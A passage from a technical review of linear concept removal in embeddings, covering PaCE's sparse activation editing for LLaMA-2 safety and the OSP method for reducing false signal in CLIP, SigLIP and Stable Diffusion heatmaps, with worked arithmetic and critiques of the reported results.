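The score of 0.6 for "red" after subtraction comes from the embedding of "apple" itself, perhaps because apples are often red, and does not mean that the removal failed. For any mixture a · red + b · apple, projection leaves b · (0, 0.8) and subtraction leaves b · (0.6, 0.8). Neither result contains a, so neither can be used to tell a red apple from a green one.

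Both operations are projections in the mathematical sense, and both send exactly the multiples of "red" to zero. They differ only in where they send other vectors. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that any two projections that send the same vectors to zero lead to identical predictions if one retrains a linear classifier on the edited vectors, as long as the training has a unique solution and no penalty on large weights. Intuitively, an invertible linear map turns one set of edited vectors into the other, and the retrained classifier can adjust its weights to compensate.

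The result doesn't extend to frozen models such as CLIP, whose weights were fitted to the unedited vectors. Users compare the edited CLIP embedding with ordinary embeddings from the same encoders, so a remaining cosine of 0.6 with "red" directly affects the score.

For frozen models, Holstege and colleagues favour an oblique projection. Their method, SPLICE, is unrelated to SpLiCE and estimates directions from labelled data. If the task is to predict a profession from a CV without using gender, the projection sends the directions that vary with gender to zero and leaves the directions that vary with profession unchanged. Subtraction does the same for the red apple, sending "red" to zero and leaving "apple" unchanged. No map can meet both conditions if the two sets of directions overlap, because it would have to both delete and preserve the shared direction.

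An oblique projection can also change an embedding less than an orthogonal one. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts so that no linear classifier can detect them, gives an example with two coordinates. The first, X₁, is +1 or −1 at random. The second is X₁ + Z, where Z is the concept to erase and is also +1 or −1, independently of X₁. Both methods remove all information about Z. The orthogonal method sets the second coordinate to zero, which changes the vector by an average squared distance of 2. The oblique method replaces the second coordinate with X₁, which reduces the average to 1.

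This example has the same structure as the red apple example, with different numbers. Every data point is X₁ times (1, 1) plus Z times (0, 1), and the oblique method subtracts only the Z times (0, 1). This smaller edit requires knowing how the unwanted concept combines with the rest, which in this case is learned from data.

These results are for a single linear map applied to every vector. A sparse code selects different atoms for different vectors, so the results are only a guide to what happens when one subtracts by coefficient with a large dictionary.

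### How PaCE subtracts by coefficient

PaCE (Parsimonious Concept Engineering) is the fullest attempt to do this, though it edits language models rather than CLIP. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and the vector each layer outputs is called an activation. Luo and colleagues decompose activations the way SpLiCE decomposes image embeddings, to remove harmful content before it reaches the model's answer.

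The concept dictionary starts with the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. For each word, GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios that illustrate it, more than 1.2 million in total. The scenarios were then run through the language model. Each concept's direction is the main direction, found by principal component analysis, of the differences between the model's activations for that concept and its activations for others. Each layer has its own dictionary.

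GPT-4 then sorted the concepts into benign and undesirable for a given task and ranked the undesirable ones. If the task is to make answers less toxic, "harmful" is undesirable, while "bird" and "laptop" are benign. This step must be repeated for each new task, but the directions stay the same.

When a prompt comes in, PaCE decomposes its activation with the elastic net, sets the weights of the undesirable concepts to zero, and adds the residual back:

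x′ = r + Σ over benign j of w_j d_j = x − Σ over undesirable j of w_j d_j

The edited vector replaces the original and goes to the next layer. Luo and colleagues keep the residual because it may contain useful information, such as grammar, that no concept in the dictionary covers.

In the earlier elastic net notation, their settings are λ = 0.0475 and ρ = 0.0025. Penalties this small hardly affect the red apple example. The weight on "red" would be 0.97 instead of 1, leaving 0.03 times the "red" vector in the residual.

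The PaCE experiments edited 19 layers. They used only the 10,000 most frequent concepts because safety scores had nearly stopped rising by 9,000. PaCE computes the weights once, for the first word of the answer, and reuses them for every later word. In effect, it subtracts a fixed vector throughout the answer, with a strength that depends on the prompt.

### Projection and vector subtraction as special cases

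Luo and colleagues prove that two older methods are special cases of this scheme. One is orthogonal projection, which results when the dictionary contains only undesirable concepts and the penalty is zero. The weights then come from ordinary least squares, so the residual is perpendicular to every atom. Since every atom is undesirable, PaCE subtracts the whole fit and leaves only this residual.

The two kinds of projection therefore differ in whether the dictionary also contains the wanted concepts. With "red" as the only atom, its weight in the red apple is 1.6. Adding "apple" to the dictionary lowers it to 1, because the 0.6 that comes from the overlap now counts towards "apple". If a wanted concept is missing, least squares adds its overlap to the weights of the unwanted atoms, and PaCE removes that too. This is why the dictionary needs thousands of benign concepts.

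The other special case is vector subtraction, which subtracts a fixed amount s of one direction d from every input. No single value of s suits both a red apple and a green apple. Setting s = 1 is exactly right for the red apple, but it changes the green apple's vector, which is just "apple", to (−0.4, 0.8), which points away from "red".

To recover this method, Luo and colleagues use a dictionary with one atom and a penalty of ρw². The best weight is then

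w = (x · d) / (1 + ρ)

and a suitable ρ above −1 gives a subtraction of any size. The equivalence is looser than it sounds, since ρ has to change with the input. Subtracting one copy of "red" takes a ρ of 0.6 for the red apple and −0.4 for the green one, and a negative ρ rewards large weights instead of penalising them. If x · d is negative, the formula adds d instead of subtracting it.

### What PaCE achieved

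Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Both are long out of date, so the results are useful for comparing the methods but not for judging how current models behave.

The main test used only jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers) that had worked on the unedited model. An automatic scorer rated the safety of each answer, shown here as a percentage. The last row shows how much general ability the edited model retained, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

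| | 7B, unedited | 7B, orthogonal | 7B, PaCE | 13B, unedited | 13B, orthogonal | 13B, PaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political sensitivity | 17.6 | 50.7 | 69.6 | 8.0 | 51.1 | 93.7 |
| Pornography | 19.5 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 23.7 | 82.6 | 97.9 |
| Ethics and morality | 10.1 | 50.2 | 58.2 | 13.6 | 50.6 | 97.7 |
| Illegal activities | 7.8 | 47.5 | 75.3 | 19.8 | 72.4 | 94.9 |
| Mental harm | 11.3 | 67.0 | 94.2 | 18.3 | 52.3 | 98.9 |
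| Offensiveness | 17.2 | 50.1 | 62.3 | 21.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 |
| Physical harm | 22.6 | 74.9 | 80.8 | 13.6 | 51.4 | 99.3 |
| Privacy and property | 11.8 | 65.7 | 72.8 | 14.0 | 65.1 | 90.8 |
| Unfairness and bias | 17.2 | 66.4 | 88.3 | 16.7 | 75.5 | 98.9 |
| MMLU accuracy | 43.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 54.1 |

PaCE was safer than orthogonal projection in every category except pornography on the 7B model. Its average score over the nine categories was 72.0 on the 7B model, against 58.9 for projection, and 96.5 on the 13B model, against 62.1. PaCE also reduced MMLU accuracy less. The safety gap was much smaller on attacks that append an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, where the 7B model scored 96.7 with PaCE and 92.8 with projection. Luo and colleagues suggest that the decomposition is more useful for stories and role play because they mix many concepts.

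However, the orthogonal baseline removed one concept, "harmful", while PaCE removed fifty. The methods therefore differ in both the kind of projection and the number of concepts removed, so the table can't show which caused the difference in results.

Luo and colleagues added the parts of PaCE one by one in an ablation on the 7B model, and the results suggest that its advantage comes from the number of concepts removed. With the full dictionary of 10,000 concepts but only "harmful" removed, PaCE scored 57.6, about the same as the orthogonal baseline's average of 58.9. Removing a hand-picked cluster of 27 violent concepts raised the score to 62.3. Removing ten concepts chosen by GPT-4 gave 65.1, and removing fifty gave 76.5. That last score should match the average of 72.0 in the main results but doesn't, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, there is no sign that oblique projection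 makes a model safer than orthogonal projection when both remove a single concept.

A fair test would project out the same fifty directions orthogonally. Luo and colleagues decided against it, arguing that removing so many concepts without a decomposition would push the activation too far from its original value and damage the model's language. That is plausible for vector subtraction, where fifty fixed subtractions add up, but less obvious for a joint orthogonal projection, which can never lengthen a vector. Fifty directions span about 1% of the 13B model's 5,120 dimensions, so a vector pointing in a random direction would lose about 1% of its squared length. Real activations may well lose more, and finding out how much would require an experiment.

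The MMLU results are better evidence for oblique projection, because removing more concepts puts PaCE at a disadvantage here. It removed fifty times as many as the orthogonal baseline but lost only 6.3 percentage points on the 7B model, compared with 9.3 for the baseline. This fits the geometry, since the sparse code for a harmless exam question should have little weight on concepts like "murder", leaving little to subtract. Orthogonal projection removes the activation's entire component along the "harmful" direction, including the part that harmless concepts contribute. Alternatively, PaCE may have made smaller edits to the activations for these questions because the elastic net shrinks all the weights.

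### Does the solver matter?

The choice of solver matters more when subtracting by coefficient, because the edit depends on the individual weights. Luo and colleagues compared OMP with the elastic net on the 7B model:

| Solver | Seconds per decomposition | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OMP, 50 atoms | 0.045 | 63.1 |
| OMP, 100 atoms | 0.182 | 64.4 |
| OMP, 150 atoms | 0.381 | 66.9 |
| OMP, 200 atoms | 0.749 | 70.8 |
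| Elastic net | 0.411 | 72.0 |

OMP with 50 atoms was nine times as fast as the elastic net but scored about nine points lower on safety. With 200 atoms it was nearly as safe, but took longer. OMP was probably less safe because only 50 of the 10,000 concepts were marked for removal, and a short code may contain few of them. If OMP represents a violent prompt with an unmarked near-synonym of "murder", the weight on "murder" is zero and PaCE removes nothing. The elastic net spreads the weight over similar concepts, so some of it is more likely to fall on a marked one.

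Sparsity may matter less than you would expect from the method's name. The safety score was 68.9 with only the squared penalty, which leaves nearly every weight non-zero, and 66.5 with only the absolute-value penalty, which makes the code sparse. Mixtures of the two scored between 65.4 and 72.0 without a steady trend, so much of this variation could be noise.

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (2026) later applied the same division into desirable and undesirable concepts to models that take images as well as text. Its method is called DACO.

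### A single word is not a mixture

Subtracting by coefficient suits vectors that combine several concepts, such as the activation for a long prompt or the embedding of a photograph. It does nothing for the embedding of a single word. If the dictionary contains "cat", the best code for "cat" is "cat" itself, so the coefficient for "dog" is zero and the overlap with "dog" remains.

If the dictionary left out "cat" but kept other wanted concepts, such as "whiskers", the decomposition would put some weight on "dog", and the amount would depend on which other concepts the dictionary contained. With only the distractors left in the dictionary, the operation becomes orthogonal projection, which reduces the cosine with "dog" to zero but also removes whatever "cat" and "dog" have in common.

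## How is a text query cleaned of what it shares with other concepts?

OSP applies this kind of projection to the embedding of the text query used to produce a heatmap. The heatmap method then uses the residual as its query, while the model and the photograph stay the same. Bilgiç and colleagues justify this by arguing that if a heatmap is a linear function of the text embedding, anything removed from the embedding also disappears from the heatmap.

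### How a heatmap depends on the text

The image encoder divides a photograph into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. The simplest heatmap gives each patch the inner product of its vector z with the text embedding t:

V(t) = z · t

Other methods replace the inner product with another function f of the image's features and the text embedding:

V(t) = f(image, t)

This function is linear in t if, for any embeddings a and b and any number α,

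f(image, αa + b) = α f(image, a) + f(image, b)

The heatmap for a weighted sum of two embeddings is the same weighted sum of their heatmaps. The inner product has this property.

Bilgiç and colleagues tested OSP with five more elaborate methods. All but DAAM use gradients, which measure how much the match between image and text would change if a number inside the image encoder changed slightly. Most also use attention maps, which record how much each patch draws on every other patch. Each layer of the network has several maps, one per "head".

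- GradCAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), treats a layer's output as a stack of grids, each responding to one kind of visual pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds them up, and sets negative values to zero.
- LeGrad, by Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), uses the gradients of the attention maps themselves as the heatmap. It sets the negative ones to zero and averages the rest over heads and layers.
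- CheferCAM, from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), multiplies each attention value by its gradient, keeps the positive products, and combines the layers by matrix multiplication.
- AttentionCAM uses only the last attention layer. It goes back to a baseline in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which applies GradCAM to that layer's heads.
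- DAAM, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) present in *What the DAAM*, is for image generators. It adds up how strongly each part of the picture attends to a word while the generator turns noise into an image. To use it on an existing photograph, Bilgiç and colleagues add a little noise and run a single denoising step.

These names don't always identify a specific computation. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to this kind of image encoder, and found that most don't fully specify what they computed. As written, the GradCAM formula that Bilgiç and colleagues give takes the gradient of the match score with respect to the text embedding. That gradient is the image embedding, so the heatmap would be the same for every query. This is probably a notation error. The original method takes the gradient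 with respect to the image features, and that gradient does depend on the text.

### The leakage lemma

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. Let a be the embedding of "dog" and b the embedding of "cat", both of length one, with an angle θ between them. As before, b splits into a part along a and a part perpendicular to it:

b = cos θ · a + b⊥

If f is linear, the heatmap splits in the same way:

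V(b) = cos θ · V(a) + f(image, b⊥)

This result, the leakage lemma, means that the heatmap for the absent cat contains the heatmap for the dog, scaled by the cosine between the embeddings of the two names. Bilgiç and colleagues call this first term the ghost signal. At a cosine of 0.6, the ghost signal is 60% as strong as the dog's own heatmap, but it can look just as bright when displayed, because methods such as LeGrad rescale every heatmap to run from 0 to 1. If the second term were zero, the displayed heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" would be identical.

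The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove that the query "cat" highlights the dog. The second term also responds to the dog, and it can be positive or negative. Take "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0.6, 0.8), and consider two patches that both show part of the dog:

| Patch vector | Score for "dog" | Ghost in the "cat" score | Second term | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |
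| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The ghost is the same in both patches, but "cat" does not respond to one and responds to the other more strongly than "dog" does. This may be why the overlap between names explained so little of the false signal in the correlations Bilgiç and colleagues measured.

The ghost alone also does not meet the paper's definition of hallucination, which requires the absent concept's heatmap to have an average at least as high as that of the present object's heatmap. If the dog's average is positive, the ghost's average is only cos θ times as large. At a cosine of 0.6, the second term has to supply the remaining 40% of the dog's average, and nothing in the lemma accounts for that 40%.

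Some independent evidence suggests that related words share heatmaps. Tang and colleagues generated images from prompts that named two objects, and measured how much the two words' heatmaps overlapped, as a percentage of the area they covered together. The overlap was 46.7% for objects of the same kind, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and 22.9% for unrelated ones. Part of this difference arose because the generator more often failed to draw both objects when they were related, and the overlap was higher in failed images. But relatedness also raised the overlap separately from these failures.

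### Several objects in one picture

The lemma extends to photographs with more than one object. If the objects present have embeddings a₁ to a_m, least squares gives the weighted sum of them that is closest to b, and

V(b) = β₁V(a₁) + … + β_mV(a_m) + f(image, b⊥)

where b⊥ is now perpendicular to all of them. One of the test pictures shows a horse and a dog, and the query is "sheep". If all three names had a cosine of 0.6 with one another, both weights would be 0.375. That looks like a weaker ghost than before, but the heatmap for "horse" also contains 0.6 of the heatmap for "dog". Counting ghosts alone, the total on the dog is 0.375 × 1.6 = 0.6, the same as with one object.

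Bilgiç and colleagues describe the ghost as spread over the objects in proportion to their similarity to the absent concept. This is exact only when the objects' embeddings are perpendicular to each other. If "sheep" had a cosine of 0.7 with "horse" and 0.3 with "dog", and "horse" and "dog" had a cosine of 0.6 with each other, the weights would be 0.81 for "horse" and −0.19 for "dog", despite the positive similarity between "dog" and "sheep".

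### The procedure

OSP has five steps:

1. Collect a list of distractors for the wanted concept, for example other class names or suggestions from a language model.
2. Drop every distractor whose cosine with the wanted concept is above a cut-off, so that near-synonyms don't delete the concept itself.
3. Run OMP on the embedding of the wanted concept for T steps, with the remaining distractors as the dictionary.
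4. Scale the residual to length one.
5. Give the residual to the heatmap method in place of the original embedding.

The cut-off ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 across the experiments, and T from 2 to 32. Computing a residual from eight atoms took about 1 to 4 milliseconds, depending on the hardware and the size of the dictionary.

With "dog" as the only distractor and a cosine of 0.6, the cleaned query is (cat − 0.6 · dog) / 0.8. For a linear method, the cleaned heatmap is therefore

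(V(cat) − 0.6 · V(dog)) / 0.8

So OSP has the same effect as making a heatmap for every selected distractor and subtracting a fixed share of each from the query's heatmap. The shares depend only on the text, so for the query "cat", OSP subtracts the same share of the "dog" heatmap whether the photograph shows a dog, a cat or an empty street.

The cut-off excludes the concepts that overlap most with the wanted one, which should also leak the most. When the distractors were ImageNet class names, the cut-off for CLIP was 0.5 or 0.55 with all four gradient-based methods. The median cosine between class names is 0.61, so more than half of all pairs exceed the cut-off. If "cat" and "dog" had a cosine of 0.6, "dog" would be excluded from the distractors for "cat", and OSP could reduce the ghost of "dog" only through other distractors. Removing one distractor with a cosine of 0.5 to both words would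 lower the cosine between the query and "dog" from 0.6 to 0.4.

Bilgiç and colleagues observed that raising the cut-off above 0.9 often suppresses false heatmaps much more. They kept it lower in most settings because they also wanted accurate heatmaps for objects that are in the picture.

### What any distractor would remove

An unrelated distractor can help too, because nearly all text embeddings contain a large common component. Suppose this component makes up 60% of the squared length of each class name's embedding, and the remainder is perpendicular to the remainder of every other class name. Projecting out any one distractor then reduces the common share of the query from 60% to 15%, and projecting out five reduces it to about 2%. The choice of distractors makes no difference in this model. Some of OSP's benefit may therefore come from removing the common component rather than from removing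 what similar classes, such as cats and dogs, share.

The component that a text query shares with other concepts seems to cause false signal by itself. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave CLIP an empty string as the query and still got a heatmap with bright spots. The spots closely resembled the noise in heatmaps for real labels, so the noise can't come from the meaning of the label.

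Their remedy resembles OSP. It multiplies the image features by each label's text features, averages the products over all labels, and subtracts the average. Because the products are linear in the text features, this amounts to subtracting a weighted average of the labels' embeddings from the query. Labels that match the photograph well get larger weights, so if the photograph shows a prominent dog, "dog" makes up more of what is subtracted. OSP does not take the photograph into account.

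Bilgiç and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to edit text embeddings to improve heatmaps. The claim is narrow, given this earlier work. *TeD-Loc* (2025), a method for locating objects, also makes the embeddings of class names perpendicular to one another. On a set of bird photographs, this raised the share of images with both the right species and the right location from 54.8% to 91.7%. Most of the gain came from identifying species more accurately (93%, up from 56%). Location accuracy alone was already 97.7% and rose by one point.

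Changing the text can't fix some errors in CLIP's heatmaps. Li and colleagues found that the heatmaps often highlight the background instead of the object, which they attribute to attention layers that link patches showing different things. They corrected this by changing how the image encoder computes attention.

### Cleaning an image generator's attention keys

DAAM needs a different version of OSP because an image generator compares the picture with separate vectors for each word, not with a single text embedding. In each attention head, every word has a vector called a key, and every location in the picture has a vector called a query (distinct from the user's text query). Their inner product determines how strongly the location attends to the word. OSP therefore removes what the wanted word's key shares with the distractors' keys, separately in each layer and head.

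The main text of the OSP paper defines the cleaned key as an OMP residual. The implementation details give another formula:

k′ = k − β · (sum of the projections of k onto each distractor's key)

The strength β ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 and was most often 0.1. With a single distractor, a strength of 0.1 leaves 90% of the overlap, so the cleaned key is still far from orthogonal to it.

With several distractors, the formula can also subtract too much. It projects k onto each distractor separately and adds the results, so it counts what the distractors share more than once. OMP avoids this by fitting all the weights together. For example, if the wanted key and two distractor keys all have length one and a cosine of 0.6 with one another, subtracting at full strength changes the wanted key's inner product with each distractor from 0.6 to −0.36, while a joint projection changes it to zero.

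A low strength partly compensates for the double counting, but the right value depends on the number of distractors. Under the same assumptions, a strength of 0.1 has these effects:

| Distractors | Inner product with each distractor, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.6 | −0.29 |

The experiments used a strength of 0.1 with 2 to 27 distractors. The cosines between keys are unknown and probably vary from head to head, so the true effects may be quite different. But β doesn't simply set a point between no removal and full removal, and this version doesn't guarantee orthogonality as OMP does.

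### How far the methods are from linear

The leakage lemma assumes that the heatmap is linear in the text embedding. In their original form, none of the five methods is:

| Method | Departure from linearity |
|---|---|
| GradCAM | Sets negative values to zero after adding up the grids |
| LeGrad | Sets negative gradients to zero before averaging, then rescales the heatmap |
| CheferCAM | Keeps only positive products, then multiplies the layers together |
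| AttentionCAM | Sets negative values to zero |
| DAAM | Passes the attention scores through a softmax, which makes the words compete |

Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge this for CheferCAM, AttentionCAM and DAAM. They treat GradCAM and LeGrad as linear, but their formulas leave out the step where both methods discard negative values.

How much it matters that negative scores are set to zero depends on when this happens. GradCAM does it last, which probably helps OSP, because a cleaned query can have a negative score on the distractor's region. Selvaraju and colleagues included the step for a similar reason, since they expected negative pixels to belong to other categories.

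LeGrad sets negative gradients to zero before it averages across heads. Suppose cleaning the query leaves a patch with a gradient of +1 in one head and −1 in another. A linear method would average these to zero, but LeGrad replaces the −1 with zero, which gives an average of 0.5. CheferCAM also discards negative values in each layer before it combines the layers. A query can therefore have no net response to the dog and still produce a bright spot there.

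Because CheferCAM multiplies across layers, the simple proportion in the lemma no longer holds. If each of two layers contributes an amount m to a patch, the total is (1 + m)² − 1, which is 3 when m is 1 and 1.25 when m is 0.5. Halving the ghost in each layer therefore reduces it to about 42% of its original strength instead of 50%, which works in OSP's favour.

In DAAM, a word with a score of zero still gets some attention, because the softmax raises e to the power of each word's score and divides by the total. If two words both score 2 at some location, each gets half of the attention. If cleaning lowers one of the scores to 0, that word still gets 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. Its score would have to be well below zero for its share to be close to zero.

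One of three replies from Bilgiç and colleagues is that any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and that OSP rotates the embedding only a little. The size of the rotation matters because the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance. Removing a single atom whose cosine with the embedding is 0.6 leaves a residual of length 0.8. This residual is perpendicular to the removed atom, so its cosine with the original embedding is also 0.8, and the query has turned by 37 degrees.

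That isn't small for this space, since the query moves a distance of 0.63 and "cat" and "dog" are only 0.89 apart. Removing more atoms increases the angle. If all the cosines were 0.6, removing 5 atoms would turn the query by 47 degrees, and removing 20 would turn it by 50. The linear approximation would have to hold over distances large enough that the query could have become a different word. It might, but the paper doesn't measure the error, and functions that set negative values to zero aren't smooth.

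Their second reply is that the ghost enters CheferCAM linearly at every layer, before the method discards negative values. This is true and makes it plausible that removing the ghost early reduces it later, but it doesn't show how large the reduction is.

The third reply is the empirical result that OSP also improved the average scores of the methods they accept as non-linear. This is the most convincing of the three replies if the aim is a better heatmap. It is weaker evidence for the lemma, because removing the component common to all texts could improve the same scores.

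### What a cleaned query still responds to

The residual is orthogonal only to the atoms that OMP selected. If the photograph shows a fox and the list for "cat" contains only terms for dogs and sofas, the lemma still predicts a ghost on the fox, though the ghost is weaker if "fox" and "dog" overlap.

Even for a selected distractor, the cleaned query is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the distractor's text embedding. Bilgiç and colleagues argue that if a distractor explains a region of the image, its contribution to the cleaned heatmap vanishes. This would follow if, for example, the patch vectors on a dog were multiples of the text embedding of "dog", but a modality gap separates image embeddings from text embeddings. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) confirms this gap for SigLIP, the second model in the OSP experiments.

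The same concept can also have different directions in images and texts. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder (a network that learns a dictionary of directions from data) on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. They paired directions that tended to be active together on photographs and their captions. In CLIP, the cosine between the image and text directions was only 0.58 for "baseball" and 0.50 for "policeman". A query perpendicular to the text direction for "baseball" could therefore have a cosine of up to 0.81 with the image direction. Errors in the learned directions may explain some of this gap, but Lee and colleagues found a gap in all four models they tested, even for the most closely matched pairs.

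The effect on a heatmap is easiest to see with scores of a realistic size, since CLIP's cosines between images and matching texts are often only 0.2 to 0.3. Suppose a patch on the dog scores 0.25 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat", and a patch on a cat scores the reverse. After projecting "dog" out of "cat" at a cosine of 0.6, the scores are:

| Patch | Score for "cat" | Score for the cleaned query |
|---|---|---|
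| On the cat | 0.25 | (0.25 − 0.6 × 0.20) / 0.8 = 0.16 |
| On the dog | 0.20 | (0.20 − 0.6 × 0.25) / 0.8 = 0.06 |

The dog's score would be zero only if its original score for "cat" had been exactly 0.15. OSP still helps, because the cat now scores 2.6 times as high as the dog, up from 1.25. But if the photograph contains only the dog, the dog's 0.06 may be the highest score in it, and a method that stretches every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 will display the dog at full brightness.

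## Does a cleaned query give more accurate heatmaps?

The arithmetic suggests that cleaning a query weakens false heat but doesn't remove all of it. Bilgiç and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with pixel-level outlines of the main object. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for the object in it and another for a randomly chosen class that was absent, first with the original queries and then with the cleaned ones.

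The experiment covered nine combinations of heatmap method and model. Four gradient-based methods ran on both CLIP and SigLIP, and DAAM ran on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. In the main results, the distractors for each class came from a list of 40 words written by Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash.

### How the heatmaps are scored

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well a heatmap matches an object's outline. The pixels above a cut-off form a mask, and the area the mask shares with the object is divided by the total area the two cover. mIoU is the average of these ratios. When the query names a class that is absent from the picture, the mask is compared with the outline of the object that is present, so a lower score is better.

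AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses both heatmaps. Pixels on the object in the first heatmap should be hot, while the rest of that heatmap and all of the absent class's heatmap should be cold. AUROC is the probability that a random pixel that should be hot has a higher value than a random pixel that should be cold. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%.

The results with the Gemini distractors, from the lowest baseline to the highest:

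| Method and model | AUROC, original query | AUROC, cleaned query | Change in mIoU, object present | Change in mIoU, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionCAM, CLIP | 52.68 | 67.73 | +7.82 | +3.29 |
| CheferCAM, SigLIP | 55.47 | 62.64 | +1.94 | +1.80 |
| GradCAM, CLIP | 65.39 | 71.82 | +6.75 | +0.40 |
| GradCAM, SigLIP | 67.07 | 73.01 | +4.57 | +2.43 |
| LeGrad, SigLIP | 74.42 | 74.73 | +1.67 | −2.59 |
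| CheferCAM, CLIP | 77.63 | 80.14 | +2.61 | −1.89 |
| LeGrad, CLIP | 79.62 | 80.64 | +2.67 | −0.14 |
| AttentionCAM, SigLIP | 80.49 | 83.45 | +2.11 | −1.49 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 83.07 | 85.48 | +0.63 | −0.46 |

AUROC rose for all nine pairs, by 4.87 points on average, but the gains were largest where the original heatmaps were worst. The four pairs that started below 70 gained between 5.9 and 15.1 points, and the other five gained between 0.3 and 3.0. AttentionCAM on CLIP, which started close to chance, accounted for about a third of the total gain. Even after cleaning, it scored well below LeGrad on CLIP with the original query, so switching to LeGrad would improve its heatmaps more than adding OSP.

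LeGrad's gain of 1.02 AUROC points on CLIP is small enough to be doubtful. Bilgiç and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and LeGrad's AUROC with the original query is about 79.6 in three of their ImageNet tables but 77.62 in the fourth. The difference might come from a new sample of absent classes or a misprint, but it is about twice the gain.

### Is there less false heat?

Bilgiç and colleagues describe AUROC as a direct measure of how well OSP reduces hallucination. It also rewards an accurate outline of the object that is present, and that can outweigh everything else. Imagine a method that ignores the query and always outlines the main object perfectly, so that the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" are identical. If the object fills a third of the picture, four fifths of the pixels that should be cold are background, and the object's pixels beat all of them. The remaining fifth lie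 on the object in the absent class's heatmap, where they tie and count half. The AUROC is

0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9

or 90%, which is higher than any score in the table, from a method that highlights the dog whenever someone asks for a cat.

The mIoU for absent objects is closer to what OSP is supposed to reduce, but it rose by only 0.15 points on average, compared with 3.41 points for objects that were present. It rose only in the four pairs with the largest AUROC gains. In those pairs, the heatmap for the absent class covered the object in the picture better after cleaning.

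The choice of cut-off doesn't explain this. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a heatmap ranks the object's pixels above the rest, without using a cut-off, and it also rose for absent objects in all four pairs and in seven of the nine overall. Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge that scores for absent objects sometimes increase but argue that the gap between present and absent objects still widens. It does on average, mostly because heatmaps improved for objects that were present. A cleaned query could also make the absent class's heatmap fainter everywhere, which would improve AUROC without changing mAP. For LeGrad, however, rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 would hide uniform dimming.

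Because the absent classes are chosen at random, the experiment is also a weak test of the leakage lemma, according to which a query's heatmap contains a scaled copy of a related object's heatmap. For a photograph of a dog, the absent class is more likely to be an unrelated object such as a teapot than a related one such as a cat. A list of distractors written for "teapot" would rarely include "dog", so OSP would seldom remove the object in the picture.

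### The settings and the cut-off

Bilgiç and colleagues tuned OSP separately for each pair and each source of distractors, using a grid search on 20 images. The search covered the number of atoms, the similarity limit for distractors and the cut-off for the mask. It maximised this objective:

(gains for present objects) − (gains for absent objects) + (gain in AUROC)

The gains in the two brackets are sums over mIoU, pixel accuracy and mAP, so the search optimised the same measures that the paper reports. Twenty images are less than half a percent of the dataset, so they could hardly have inflated the averages even if they were also in the test set. A more likely problem is that the search picks poor settings with so few images. For LeGrad on CLIP, it chose 27 atoms, which gave the gain of 1.02 points, while a separate experiment with five atoms gave 2.54.

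The original queries don't seem to have had the same cut-off tuning. LeGrad's baseline mIoU on CLIP is 58.66, the same figure that Bousselham and colleagues published for LeGrad with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. It stays at 58.66 in every ImageNet table, although the tuned cut-off varies between 0.35 and 0.4. For AttentionCAM and GradCAM on CLIP, which had the largest mIoU gains, the tuned cut-off was 0.1. A lower cut-off produces a larger mask, which can by itself raise mIoU if the old mask was too small. Some of the mIoU gain may therefore come from the cut-off rather than the query. AUROC and mAP don't depend on a chosen cut-off, and mAP for present objects rose in all nine pairs, by 2.62 points on average.

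The gains also depend on the distractors. With ImageNet class names instead of the Gemini lists, LeGrad's AUROC fell by 2.13 points on CLIP and 3.60 on SigLIP, and its mIoU for present objects on CLIP fell by 3.36. Bilgiç and colleagues say that class names already bring consistent improvements, which is true of the average over the nine pairs but not of LeGrad.

### Several objects and parts of objects

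MS COCO is a harder test because its photographs usually show several objects. With Gemini distractors, the average AUROC rose from 76.53 to 81.00. AttentionCAM on CLIP accounted for more than two thirds of that gain, rising from 53.84 to 81.48, while the other eight pairs gained about 1.6 points on average. Scores fell for LeGrad on CLIP (87.45 to 86.04), AttentionCAM on SigLIP (81.01 to 80.10) and DAAM (86.47 to 86.24). LeGrad with the original query produced the best CLIP heatmaps in this comparison.

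It isn't clear what the COCO scores measure. The appendix says the absent class was chosen from other objects present in the image's metadata. Taken literally, this means the "absent" object was in the picture and a correct heatmap for it would count as an error, but the sentence may just be badly worded.

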